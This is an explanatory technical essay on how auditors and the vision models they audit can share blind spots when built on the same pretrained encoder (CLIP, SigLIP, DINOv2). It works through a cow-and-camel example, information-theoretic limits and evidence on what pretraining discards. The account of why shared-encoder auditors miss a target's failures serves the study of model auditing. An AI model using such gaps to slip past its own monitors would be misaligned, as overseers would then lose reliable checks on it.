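# Shared pretrained encoders as a source of blind spots common to an auditor and the model it audits

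## Pretrained encoders, audits and spurious features

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that one group trains once on a large, general dataset and many others reuse as the first stage of their own models. In computer vision, a handful of these encoders are used in many image classifiers, deepfake detectors and chatbots that accept pictures, and in many of the tools researchers use to check such models for mistakes. If the tool and the model it checks contain the same encoder, or closely related ones, the information the encoder discards is missing from both, and a fault that depends on that information can go unnoticed. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from vision, where the encoders are best studied.

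### Encoders, representations and heads

An encoder takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs a vector, a list of usually several hundred or a few thousand numbers. This vector is the photograph's representation. A second component, the head, turns the representation into a prediction such as "cow". If x is the photograph, f the encoder and h the head, the whole model computes h(f(x)). The head receives only f(x), not the photograph.

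The encoder is trained in two stages, often by different groups. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers train it on a broad task called the pretraining objective. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) calls this task a surrogate, often just a means to an end. In the second stage, someone adapts the encoder to a task they do care about. If they keep its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) fixed and train only a new head on top, the encoder is frozen. If they continue training the encoder's weights along with the head, it is fine-tuned. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, took a network that already recognised everyday objects and trained it further to name the animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras.

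Freezing an encoder saves computation because a user can compute each representation once and store it. The largest encoders are usually frozen. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that a frozen encoder keeps its irregularities along with its acquired knowledge.

Chatbots that accept images have the same two-part design on a larger scale. An image encoder feeds a projector, a small network that converts image representations into a form the language model can process. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such systems from 70 encoders and three language models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They kept the encoder frozen while training first the projector, then the projector and the language model together. The projector and language model serve as a large head,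 but the encoder still determines which visual information reaches the language model.

### The encoders in widest use

ImageNet classifiers are the oldest of the common encoders. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that people sorted into categories, and the usual version has 1,000 categories and 1.28 million training images. A network that learns to name the category also learns a general description of the picture, so users discard the final layer and use the rest as an encoder. Some of these networks, such as ResNet and ConvNeXt, are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. Others are vision transformers, or ViTs, which cut the image into square patches and process the patches together. A name like ViT-L/14 gives the network's layout, or architecture (ViT), its size ("L" for large) and the width of a patch in pixels (14).

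Hand-sorting limits how far this approach can scale. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) instead trained CLIP on 400 million images collected from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which are trained together. Each training step scores the similarity of all N × N combinations in a batch of N image-text pairs, then raises the scores of the N true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. The batch size was 32,768, which gives more than a billion combinations per step. The trained model can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel", and the model chooses the phrase whose representation is closer to the image's. This makes CLIP useful for auditing, because a user can ask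 about any property that fits into a phrase.

SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, learns to match images with captions as CLIP does, but scores the matches differently. In CLIP, the true caption competes against every other caption in the batch. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) instead classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or not, which needs less memory. Its successor, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), was trained on WebLI, a dataset of 10 billion images with text in 109 languages. It keeps the old architecture so that existing users can swap in the new weights.

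Meta's DINOv2 encoder is trained without text. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue that captions only approximate what is in an image, so an encoder trained on captions may fail to retain what they leave out. Their method runs two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, on different crops of the same image and trains the student to match the teacher's output. It also hides some patches from the student and trains it to reproduce what the teacher computes for them. The training set holds 142 million images. The team designed the representations to be used without fine-tuning.

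Many models are built on the same few encoders, mainly because of cost. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of what happens when many decision-makers share components, observes that such expensive models pay off only if they are used repeatedly. Convenience is the other reason. The deepfake detector in *Face2Parts* (2026) uses three CLIP encoders, chosen for their effectiveness, generalization and available source code. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) puts simple heads on CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and several other encoders to detect attempts to fool a face-recognition camera. According to *Scope* (2025), CLIP-style encoders are the most popular choice for vision-language models, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series initialized its image encoder with CLIP's weights.

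Download figures roughly indicate how widely an encoder is used. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and attributed 2.1% of all downloads since 2020 to a single CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14. They counted only downloads within a year of a model's release, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses. The encoder's page showed about 6.4 million downloads for one month in mid-2026, a raw count that surely includes some of these automated downloads. On the same page, OpenAI's *Model Card* lists every deployed use of CLIP, commercial or not, as out of scope.

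Bommasani and colleagues call this convergence on a few models homogenization. Any improvement or defect in the shared model can carry over to everything built on it.

### Cows, camels and the background

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment about training a classifier to tell cows from camels when most of the cow photographs show grass and most of the camel photographs show sand. The cow example comes from Beery and colleagues, who illustrated their paper with a commercial image tagger that recognised a cow in a pasture but missed cows on a beach.

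A classifier can fit these photographs almost equally well by using the animal's hump, neck and horns or by using the colour of the ground. Training reduces errors on these photographs, and the ground colour is an easy signal that gives the right answer nearly every time, so the classifier may well learn to rely on it. It will then do well on any test set collected in the same way, but fail on a cow at the seaside.

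The animal's shape is a core feature, a property that the task is about. The ground is a spurious feature, because it correlates with the right answer in the available data but may not elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In their example, 80% of cows in one country and 90% in another stand on green pasture, while cows look the same in both. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, so grass would be a core feature for a landscape classifier.

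Either the encoder or the head can be responsible for a classifier's errors. A good general encoder will probably represent both the animal and the ground, which becomes a problem when the head relies on the ground. One remedy would be to remove the ground from the representation, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a representation that might drop the background colour. Such an encoder would be invariant to that colour, meaning that a change from green ground to beige would leave the representation the same or nearly so. Two photographs that differ only in this respect would be identically represented inputs, with f(x) = f(x′). Dropping the background colour is useful for telling cows from camels, but an encoder that dropped the hump would be invariant in the same sense and would make the classifier much worse.

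### The audit, and why the auditor needs checking

In an audit of this kind, a model or tool called the auditor examines a model called the target. In the running example, the audit tests whether the target's predictions across a dataset follow the animal or the background.

With complete labels, the auditor only has to sort the photographs into cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and compute the target's error rate in each group. If the target classifies cows on grass correctly but labels cows on sand as camels, it is relying on the ground to identify the animal. A slice is a group of inputs like these that share a property and on which a model may do worse.

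Datasets rarely have complete labels. Whoever assembled the dataset recorded "cow" or "camel" because the task required it, but had no reason to record the ground, the time of day, the fence or the photographer's watermark. Labelling all of these by hand is slow and expensive. Beery and colleagues note that hand-sorting severely limits how much wildlife-camera data biologists can use, even when the only label needed is the animal in the frame. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse problem in medical imaging. Often nobody knows which feature separates the patients a model serves well from those it serves badly, so nobody could have labelled it in advance.

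People therefore use neural networks for this work. Zero-shot CLIP can tag each photograph as grass or sand. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a representation, can test whether a property such as the type of ground can be read from that representation. Other tools search for problematic slices without being told what to look for. Most of those that Olesen and colleagues list use either the target's own representation or CLIP's.

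The auditor is now a trained network with its own encoder. It will make mistakes, and it may have learned from photographs in which cows stand on grass. Random mistakes do limited damage. If the auditor mislabels the ground in one photograph out of ten at random, the four error rates move somewhat closer together, but a large difference between them still shows. Mistakes that coincide with the target's are more serious because they can hide the target's errors. Suppose the team moves on to new, unlabelled photographs, so the auditor has to label the animal as well as the ground. If the target answers "camel" for a cow on a beach, and the auditor is misled by the same sand and also answers "camel", the audit records the target's answer as correct.

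Error correlation is the degree to which two models fail on the same inputs more often than their separate error rates imply. If each model errs on 10% of photographs and the errors are unrelated, both will err together on about 1%. A joint rate of 6% would mean strong correlation. The correlation alone would not show the cause, since almost any model would fail on a photograph taken in thick fog. A shared blind spot is a narrower concept, meaning a difference between inputs, or a failure of the target, that both the auditor and the target miss for the same reason, such as their shared encoder having discarded a detail.

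### Four degrees of sharing

How much an auditor and its target have in common is a matter of degree, and four cases cover most pairs:

1. **Same frozen weights.** Both contain the identical encoder, and neither side has changed it. Only the heads differ.
2. **Same starting weights.** Both began from one pretrained encoder, and then each side fine-tuned its copy separately, or one side did and the other left its copy frozen.
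3. **Same data or objective.** The two encoders have no weights in common, but their makers used the same training data, the same pretraining objective, or both.
4. **Different data and objective.** The makers trained the encoders separately, on different collections and for different tasks.

The same scheme works for language models, with the pretrained base model in the encoder's place.

Two encoders can both be called CLIP without sharing weights or training data. Radford and colleagues trained eight CLIP models (five ResNets and three vision transformers), each with its own weights. An auditor built on their ViT-B/32 and a target built on their ViT-L/14 therefore share training data and an objective, but no weights. Other groups have since trained CLIP models on their own data. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) lists four versions of ViT-L/14 trained on different collections: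 OpenAI's, LAION-2B, CommonPool and DataComp. *RegMean++* (2025), by contrast, uses public sets of classifiers that share starting weights, because all were fine-tuned from one CLIP encoder, each on one of eight tasks.

CLIP and DINOv2 are the standard example of encoders that differ in training data and objective, but encoder families can still overlap in both. Oquab and colleagues selected DINOv2's web images for their similarity to several curated collections, including ImageNet, so its training data partly resembles that of an ImageNet classifier. Tschannen and colleagues used the DINO line's student-teacher matching and masked patches for the last fifth of SigLIP 2's training, so SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 share part of an objective. Encoders from these families can also share an architecture, since all the families include vision transformers.

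An auditor and a model that seem to have nothing in common can still lose the same detail when images are shrunk to fit their encoders. Many CLIP and DINOv2 encoders normally take images 224 pixels wide, and small objects disappear at low resolution. A camel on the horizon, for example, may be gone before either network processes the image.

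## What two models reading the same representation cannot see

An encoder can give different photographs the same representation, just as shrinking them can make them identical. No head that receives only that representation can distinguish the original photographs.

Let φ now stand for the encoder and f for the whole target, so that f(x) = h(φ(x)), where h is the target's head. An auditor on the same frozen encoder computes a(x) = g(φ(x)) with its own head, g. Suppose two photographs x and x′ have the same representation, φ(x) = φ(x′). Then

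h(φ(x)) = h(φ(x′)) and g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)),

because a function given the same input twice returns the same output twice. The target assigns both photographs the same label, and the auditor assigns both the same verdict. This holds for every possible h and g, so a larger head for the auditor, or more data to train it on, would make no difference. Showing the auditor the target's answers would not help either, since those answers also depend on the photograph only through φ(x). Any help has to come from outside the encoder, for example from a person's label, the file's metadata or a second encoder.

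Exact equality is rare in practice. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) therefore also counts two inputs as identically represented when the distance between their representations is a small enough fraction of the representation's length, and uses such pairs to measure how many invariances two networks share. The conclusion is weaker when the representations are only nearly equal. If a head's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance, its outputs for two representations can differ by up to L times the distance between them, so a head with a large L can give nearly equal representations different labels.

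### The data-processing inequality

The data-processing inequality extends this limit from one pair of photographs to a whole collection. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at X, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the photographs show cows and half show camels, the uncertainty about the animal starts at one bit. The auditor computes its verdict from the representation, and the encoder computes the representation from the photograph, so

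I(Y; a(X)) ≤ I(Y; φ(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

In words, processing a signal cannot increase the information it contains about anything else. Y can be any property of interest, such as the animal, the ground or whether the target's answer is wrong. The same inequality holds for the target, with f in place of a. A head may have learned in training that camels usually stand on sand, but this general knowledge about photographs cannot restore what the encoder dropped from a particular one.

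### Does it matter if neither model can detect a feature?

One objection is that the shared invariance looks harmless. Suppose φ discards the colour of the ground. Repainting the grass beige then leaves f(x) unchanged, so the target does not rely on the colour, and an auditor that cannot detect the colour misses no such reliance.

This is correct, but it only concerns changes to a single photograph and doesn't guarantee that the target treats two groups of photographs alike. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee that every classifier built on it will be fair in every population, if "fair" means that the classifier gives the favourable answer equally often in both groups. Some fairness researchers had hoped that a regulator could achieve this by removing sensitive information from the representation once. That isn't enough, because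 a useful classifier gives different answers for different representations, and in some populations most members of one group will have representations that get the favourable answer while most members of the other will not. For example, an encoder might discard every trace of which wildlife camera took a picture, but if one camera stands in deep shade and the target does badly on dark pictures, it will still do badly on that camera's pictures.

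The objection also depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the encoder lost the spurious feature and not the core one, that the target still uses the auditor's encoder, and that a feature is either in the representation or not.

### When the encoder keeps the ground and loses the animal

Real encoders give some visibly different photographs nearly the same representation, as *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found for CLIP. The consequences are easy to count for a hypothetical, extreme encoder φ that records only the ground in each photograph. In this example, a team has 1,000 unlabelled photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 950 of them, the animal stands on its usual ground. The other 50 show 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass.

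Because φ records only the ground, a target that reads φ can do no better than answer "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. It is right on 950 photographs and wrong on all 50 unusual ones. To check it, the team asks an auditor to name the animal in each photograph and counts every disagreement as a possible error. If the auditor also reads φ, it learns the same rule and labels the cows on sand as camels. The team then finds no disagreements and reports 100% accuracy.

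Suppose the team instead uses an auditor with a different encoder, whose labels are right 90% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the ground. This auditor mislabels 95 of the 950 photographs the target got right, and each of these errors is a false alarm. It correctly labels 45 of the 50 photographs the target got wrong, and so disagrees with the target on them. It makes the same mistake as the target on the other five, since there are only two possible labels.

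| | Auditor on φ | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of its own labels | 95% | 90% |
| Photographs flagged | 0 | 140 |
| Real failures among them | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Accuracy it reports for the target (true value 95%) | 100% | 86% |

The independent auditor is far more useful, even though its labels are less accurate and its estimate of the target's accuracy is further from the truth. A person who checks the 140 photographs it flags will find 45 of the 50 failures. Finding that many by checking the collection in random order would take about 880 photographs on average. A person does have to check the flags, because the auditor would have raised 100 false flags even if the target had made no errors.

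The team can also correct the 86% if it knows that the auditor's labels are 90% accurate. If t is the target's true accuracy, the two should agree on a share 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) of the photographs, and setting this equal to 0.86 gives t = 95%. The correction works only if the two models' errors are unrelated. For the auditor on φ, whose labels are 95% accurate and always agree with the target's, the same formula gives the target an impossible accuracy of about 106%.

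The ground provides 0.71 of the one bit needed to identify the animal. It provides no information about which photographs the target gets wrong, because the target fails on 5% of the photographs on grass and 5% of those on sand, so no head on φ could rank the photographs by their risk of failure. A head trained on labelled examples might learn that about 5% of the target's answers are wrong, but not which ones, and that rate would no longer hold for photographs taken at a beach.

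### When fine-tuning changes the target's encoder

Suppose the target's developers fine-tune their copy of the encoder into φ_T, while the auditor keeps the original φ. Two photographs with the same representation under φ may have different representations under φ_T, so the target can use a difference between them that the auditor cannot detect.

Suppose, for example, that φ discards a small watermark in the corner of the picture, and that most of the camel photographs in the developers' training data come from one photographer who adds it. Fine-tuning can make φ_T sensitive to the watermark, and the head can come to depend on it, so that the target labels a watermarked cow "camel". φ gives the cow the same representation with or without the watermark. If watermarks are equally common on cows and camels in the photographs under audit, and unrelated to anything φ records, the mutual information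 between the watermark and φ(X) is zero, but the mutual information between the watermark and φ_T(X) is positive.

The auditor in this example can still recognise a cow, so it will flag many of the target's mistakes. But it can't find out what the mistakes have in common, because under φ the flagged cows look like an ordinary sample of cows. That is a serious failure for a tool meant to discover problematic slices. Strictly speaking, only the auditor has a blind spot here. Nanda and colleagues point out that shared invariance has a direction, and that a network whose output never changes would share every invariance of every other network, while the others would share few of its own.

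The team could build the auditor on φ_T instead. The auditor would then have access to the watermark, but it would also share every gap in the target's encoder. If fine-tuning had removed information about the animal from that encoder's representation, the audit would fail in the same way as the one with 1,000 photographs.

### When the feature is present but weak

A representation can also contain a feature in a form that one head uses easily and another method misses. In an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a small network learned to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one a simple linear function of the input and the other a complicated nonlinear one. It reported both perfectly on held-out data, but in its last layer before the output, the linear feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and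 the nonlinear one for only about 5%. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues show how this affects principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which representations vary most. It separated the inputs clearly by the linear feature and showed almost no trace of the nonlinear one.

A method based on distances would have the same trouble. Suppose the total variance is 1, each of the two features is evenly split and has its own direction, and everything else contributes the remaining 0.45. The average squared distance between two inputs is then 0.9 if they agree on both features, 1.1 if they differ only on the hard one, and 2.9 if they differ only on the easy one. A clustering algorithm will therefore split the data by the easy feature. A trained linear head doesn't have this problem, because it can give a large weight to the hard feature's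 direction and ignore the rest.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues identify at least two causes of the imbalance. One is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. Another is that a nonlinear feature can be computed in several ways, which spreads it thinly over many directions. The paper reports similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers. It adds that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a representation into interpretable parts, probably have the same weakness, since their training rewards them for reproducing whatever varies most.

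These were small networks with artificial inputs, but a comparable gap exists between two systems in real use. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested CLIP against LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses the same CLIP image encoder with frozen weights. The test used pairs of photographs that differ only in the position of an object, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. CLIP, which compares representations by cosine similarity, chose the right caption for 49.0% of photographs and got both photographs right in only 1.9% of pairs, where random guessing would give 25%. LLaVA-1.5 got 96.6% of photographs and 93.2% of pairs right. CLIP's scores are close to what the formal argument implies for identical representations, because a model that gives both photographs the same answer is right about exactly one of them, and so scores 50% on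 photographs and 0% on pairs.

If zero-shot CLIP audited LLaVA-1.5, it would thus use the target's own encoder weights and still miss a feature that the target handles well. This is mostly because the two systems use different parts of the encoder's output. The encoder produces one vector for each of 576 patches, plus a summary vector for the whole image. CLIP compares captions with the summary, while LLaVA-1.5 passes the patch vectors to its language model. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary alone, its score on left and right fell from 84.5% to 44.2%. So the summary probably lacked the position, or at least held it in a form that a large trained head could not extract. Two models that share all of an encoder's weights can therefore have different φs if they take their input from different places in it.

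### Encoders that keep almost everything

A sceptic could object that real encoders, unlike the one in the cow example, hardly ever erase a feature completely. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for decoder-only transformers, the standard architecture for chatbots: different prompts almost surely get different final representations. The squared distance between two prompts' representations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing, for any two prompts, weights that give them different representations. Randomly drawn weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into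 it. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two prompts with the same representation, and the paper's algorithm recovered the exact text from a model's internal states.

The proof doesn't cover image encoders, but frozen ones also retain far more information than their training tasks would suggest. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, trained a decoder to rebuild photographs from the patch vectors of frozen encoders. They measured how far the rebuilt photographs, as a collection, differed from the originals, so lower scores are better. DINOv2 scored 0.49, SigLIP 2 scored 0.53, and MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, scored 0.16. A standard autoencoder designed for reconstruction scored 0.62. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) likewise finds low-level detail in frozen encoders, and gets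 a better balance between rebuilding and generating images by combining an encoder's last several layers.

Two things limit what this implies for audits. First, the patch vectors of a 256×256-pixel image contain 196,608 numbers in total, as many as the image itself, but a summary vector from the same encoder contains only 768, so an auditor that works with summaries has much less information. Second, the score rewards reconstructions that look realistic as a group, and so did part of the decoder's training, so the decoder may have invented some plausible details, such as those of a fence, that the encoder did not record.

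Even so, the reply is a strong one. If an encoder gives every input its own representation, φ(x) = φ(x′) never holds for two different inputs, and the formal argument is true but never applies. However, representations can be different and still be very close together. Nikolaou and colleagues counted two representations as the same only when they were less than a millionth of a unit apart. A slightly larger difference would satisfy the theorem and be no use to a linear probe trained on a few thousand examples.

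### Usable information

What an auditor needs is information that its own kind of head can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define this precisely. Let V be the set of predictors available to a reader, for instance all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average prediction loss that any member of V can achieve on Y when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information is the difference:

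I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, the two can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original text, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message raises the usable information, whereas processing cannot raise mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

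The standard autoencoder that Zheng and colleagues used for comparison retains enough of a photograph to rebuild it well, but a linear probe on its output names the right ImageNet category only 8.0% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a probe on DINOv2. The projector in a vision-language model can also change how well a linear probe reads information. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) trained linear probes to tell which of two objects is closer to the camera. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe was right 74.0% of the time before the projector and 99.7% after it. The projector receives the photograph only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must already have contained the information in a form that a linear probe reads less accurately.

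The argument at the start of the section no longer needs identical representations. Let G be the set of heads the auditor could have and H the set the target could have. If the usable information about some property is close to zero for both G and H, neither model can detect the property in practice, even if φ gives every input its own representation. In the cow and camel example, both models would miss which animal is shown if no head in G or H could extract it from φ. If information about the property is usable for H but not for G, the target can depend on a property that the auditor misses.

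This last situation can arise even with a simple target. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) studies representations altered so that no linear classifier can predict a given concept from them. A target that chooses between more than two classes with a linear layer and a softmax, the usual final step, can still reveal the concept through the labels it picks. Suppose the inputs lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and the concept is present only at 0. No single cut separates the middle point from both ends, so a linear probe can't detect the concept. But a three-class linear head can label the points "left", "middle" and "right", and the label "middle" reveals the concept. The paper shows that the leak is limited when there are only two classes, as with cows and camels.

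Xu and colleagues took representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one class of neural network, and tried to recover the attribute with another class. On three standard fairness datasets, the protection mostly held against the class used in training and failed against others. A probe's failure to recover an attribute is therefore weak evidence that a target model with a different kind of head can't recover it.

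A difference between heads can also help the auditor. Zou and Marttinen rendered scenes in which the nearer object sits higher in the picture, the reverse of most photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the nearer object only 42.8% of the time, apparently because it relied on position in the frame. A linear probe on the model's own representations of the two objects got the order right in 99.0% of the same scenes. An auditor with that probe would catch most of the model's errors using exactly the same representation. But the probe had the advantage of training on scenes built so that height and size did not predict depth, and building them required knowing about those two cues. The gap was also much smaller on real photographs, where the depth readout scored 82.6% and the model 75.0%.

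### When two encoders contain the same information

So far the auditor and the target have mostly used one encoder or two versions of it. For two separate encoders, there needs to be a way of saying that one contains nothing the other lacks. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, supply a definition. Write Z_A for the auditor's representation of an input X and Z_T for the target's. The two are equivalent if

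I(X; Z_T | Z_A) = 0 and I(X; Z_A | Z_T) = 0.

Each expression is a conditional mutual information. The left one measures how much information about the input the target's representation adds to the auditor's, and the right one measures the reverse. If both are zero, the two representations contain the same information about every property that the input determines. Two encoders can agree completely about the animal in an image and differ about the fence behind it, so agreement about a single property does not guarantee that both expressions are zero.

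When the left quantity is large, the target may depend on details that the auditor lacks, like the watermark. When the right quantity is large, the auditor has details that the target lacks, which it needs to expose failures caused by gaps in the target's encoder. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the ground leaves 0.29 bits about the animal missing. The independent auditor's label supplies about 0.12 of those bits, which lets the auditor find 45 of the 50 failures. If both models use the same output of the same frozen encoder, both quantities are zero.

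Taken literally, the definition has the same weakness as the formal argument. If two encoders each give every input its own representation, either representation identifies the input, so both quantities are zero even if one encoder scrambles its output. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that when readers are unlimited, two representations that can be converted into each other are equally useful. Almudévar and Ortega therefore give a second version that replaces mutual information with usable information for a chosen family V. To score it, they measure how much of the variance in each representation a map in V can predict from the other, and keep the lower value.

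Enlarging V provably never lowers this score. In experiments with 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 vision models, the score was lowest when V allowed only rotations and reflections, higher when V also allowed rescaling, and highest when it allowed any affine map, meaning any linear map plus a constant shift. Two encoders can therefore look different under a strict comparison and nearly the same under a looser one, so a team that replaces the auditor's encoder may not get the independent check it hoped for. If an affine map converts the old representation into the new one and back without loss, every linear probe on one encoder has an exact counterpart on the other, and a linear auditor gains nothing from the change. The experiments don't show how often this happens with the encoders most audits use, because all 58 models were supervised classifiers and none was a transformer.

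## How pretraining decides what an encoder ignores

Whether a different encoder would give an auditor new information depends largely on how its developers pretrained it. Pretraining strengthens features that help with the pretraining task and weakens features that interfere with it, while features that make no difference may survive or fade. The three main pretraining objectives differ in which features fall into each group.

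### Classifying images with fixed labels

A network trained to classify photographs has to give all cows much the same output. Training therefore favours discarding differences between cows, such as pose or coat colour, and keeping anything that helps tell cows from camels, including the animal's shape and the ground it stands on.

Some features that help to separate categories are invisible to people. JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking photo files, leaves faint patterns in the pixels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) defined 22 compression settings and assigned one to each ImageNet category. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of ImageNet that differed in the share of photographs, from none to all, that had their category's setting. The rest had a random one. When every setting was random, a linear probe on the trained network identified a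 photograph's compression little better than chance. The probe did better as the share grew, and at high shares the network became clearly worse at classifying ordinary photographs. Probes for resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture also improved, although only compression had been tied to the categories.

The network appears to discard information about compression in its later layers. In all the networks that Stojnić and colleagues probed layer by layer, compression was easy to detect after the second of five blocks and easier after the third. In later blocks, the probe's accuracy fell in the network trained on the original ImageNet but kept rising in the one trained with a strong correlation. An auditor that took its input from a middle block might therefore detect a feature that is mostly gone from the final representation.

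### Matching two altered copies of an image

Self-supervised training uses no labels. In SimCLR, the method that *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced, the computer makes two copies of each photograph and alters each one at random by cropping it, changing its colours and blurring it. A batch of N photographs gives 2N copies, and the network turns each copy into a vector. If copies i and j come from the same photograph, the contrastive loss for i is

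ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s(i, k)/τ) ].

Here s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the vectors of copies i and j, the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when a copy is much more similar to its partner than to copies of other photographs.

A simplified example shows how random recolouring trains an encoder to ignore colour. Suppose an encoder records shape and colour with equal weight, so that the similarity between two vectors is the average of their shape and colour similarities. Without recolouring, two copies of a photograph of a cow match and have a similarity of 1. Random recolouring makes their colours unrelated, and the similarity drops to 0.5. If copies of different photographs have a similarity of 0, N is 128 and τ is 0.1, the loss is about 1.0.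 An encoder that recorded only shape would have a loss of about 0.01, so training shifts weight from colour to shape.

Cropping and blurring work in the same way. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021), a random crop covered between 8% and 100% of the picture. One copy might show a cow's head and the other its whole body, so training penalises an encoder for recording the cow's exact size or position. Blurring makes fine detail an unreliable way to match copies. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without recolouring a network could match many of them by colour alone. The SimCLR paper found that combining cropping with recolouring was crucial for good performance.

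*Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) estimated how much a representation reveals about the mix of colours in its image, and found that it reveals less when training images are recoloured more strongly. Accuracy at recognising flowers and food, which depends on colour, also fell. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) give telling red cars from yellow ones as an example of a task that needs colour. Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, confirmed that contrastive encoders become invariant to the alterations used in training, and that this largely carries over to real changes in pose and lighting. They also found that different tasks benefit from opposite invariances, so no single set of alterations suits them all.

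These invariances are only partial. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that converting every image to grey would give full invariance to colour, but that people avoid this because many tasks need colour. Encoders may retain some colour information partly because SimCLR computes its loss on the output of a small extra network, which users normally remove after training. The encoder underneath can keep some of what the loss penalises. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) compared contrastive encoders with one trained on labels and found the contrastive ones more invariant only to occlusion, where something hides part of an object.

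DINOv2's student-teacher training does not use this loss, but it also relies on recolouring, conversion to grey and blurring.

### Matching images to captions

CLIP's loss has the same form as SimCLR's, except that it pairs each photograph with its caption. Training therefore rewards the encoder for keeping whatever helps to pick out the right caption, such as objects, printed words and well-known faces. It gives little reward for keeping details that captions leave out, but it usually doesn't push the encoder strongly to discard them either, because the standard recipe does not recolour or blur the images.

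Traces of camera settings in an image can even help an encoder with its pretraining task, because they give clues to the caption. Stojnić and colleagues took about 40 million captioned web images whose files recorded the camera settings, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time.

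To test whether encoders use such clues, the team trained CLIP-style networks on three sets of 6.4 million images, in which the correlation between topics and camera settings was weak, natural or strong. Stronger correlations made the type of camera interfere more with recognising what was in a picture. The accuracy of probes for the camera settings showed no such clear pattern.

### What 47 encoders retain about the camera

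Ramos and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the three objectives, testing 47 frozen encoders: 24 trained on captions, 11 on labels and 12 by self-supervision. They processed photographs from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, in ways people can hardly notice, then trained linear probes to identify the processing. They used six settings for JPEG compression, three for sharpening, three for resizing and four for interpolation, the formula that computes new pixels when an image changes size.

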